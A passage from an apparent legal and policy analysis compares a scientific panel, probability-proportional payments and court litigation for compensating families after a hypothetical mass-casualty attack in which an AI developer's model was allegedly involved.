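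A lot of money would depend on the wording of the agreement. If the panel answers each of the three questions separately, and each yes binds the developer, the families win at the 100-death threshold with a combined probability of 44 percent, but they lose if the panel answers a single question about the whole claim. The developer's lawyers would notice this, so negotiating the agreement could take longer than the scientific assessment. Families in Southland who stayed out of the agreement could still sue.

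The parties could also agree to payments in proportion to the probability of causation, which would give every family 26 percent of a normal award. If a normal award were $1 million, the total would be about $140 million, the same as identifying the 140 victims and paying their families in full. Some families would receive much less than they had lost, but none would spend years arguing about whether a relative would have survived. A panel is the best choice when thousands of claims depend on the same scientific question and both sides would rather have it answered than keep litigating.

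Relying on courts alone would be the slowest arrangement. Nothing would happen until a family sued, and by then the developer may have deleted its older logs. Different juries could reach different death tolls. In a state that tells jurors to find for the plaintiff on each element, families could win on evidence that would lose in a neighboring state. Families in Southland might have to sue in Northland, because Northland's courts could refuse to enforce a Southland judgment.

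Yet a court is the only one of the six arrangements that can force the developer to produce its records, let the developer challenge every witness, and then order it to pay. Using a court also requires no new law. A criminal court could try the attacker without deciding whether 50 or 100 people had died, or whether he could have carried out the attack with another model, because prosecutors would only have to prove what he did and that it killed someone. Families with clear medical records could sue for ordinary negligence without having to meet the catastrophe threshold.
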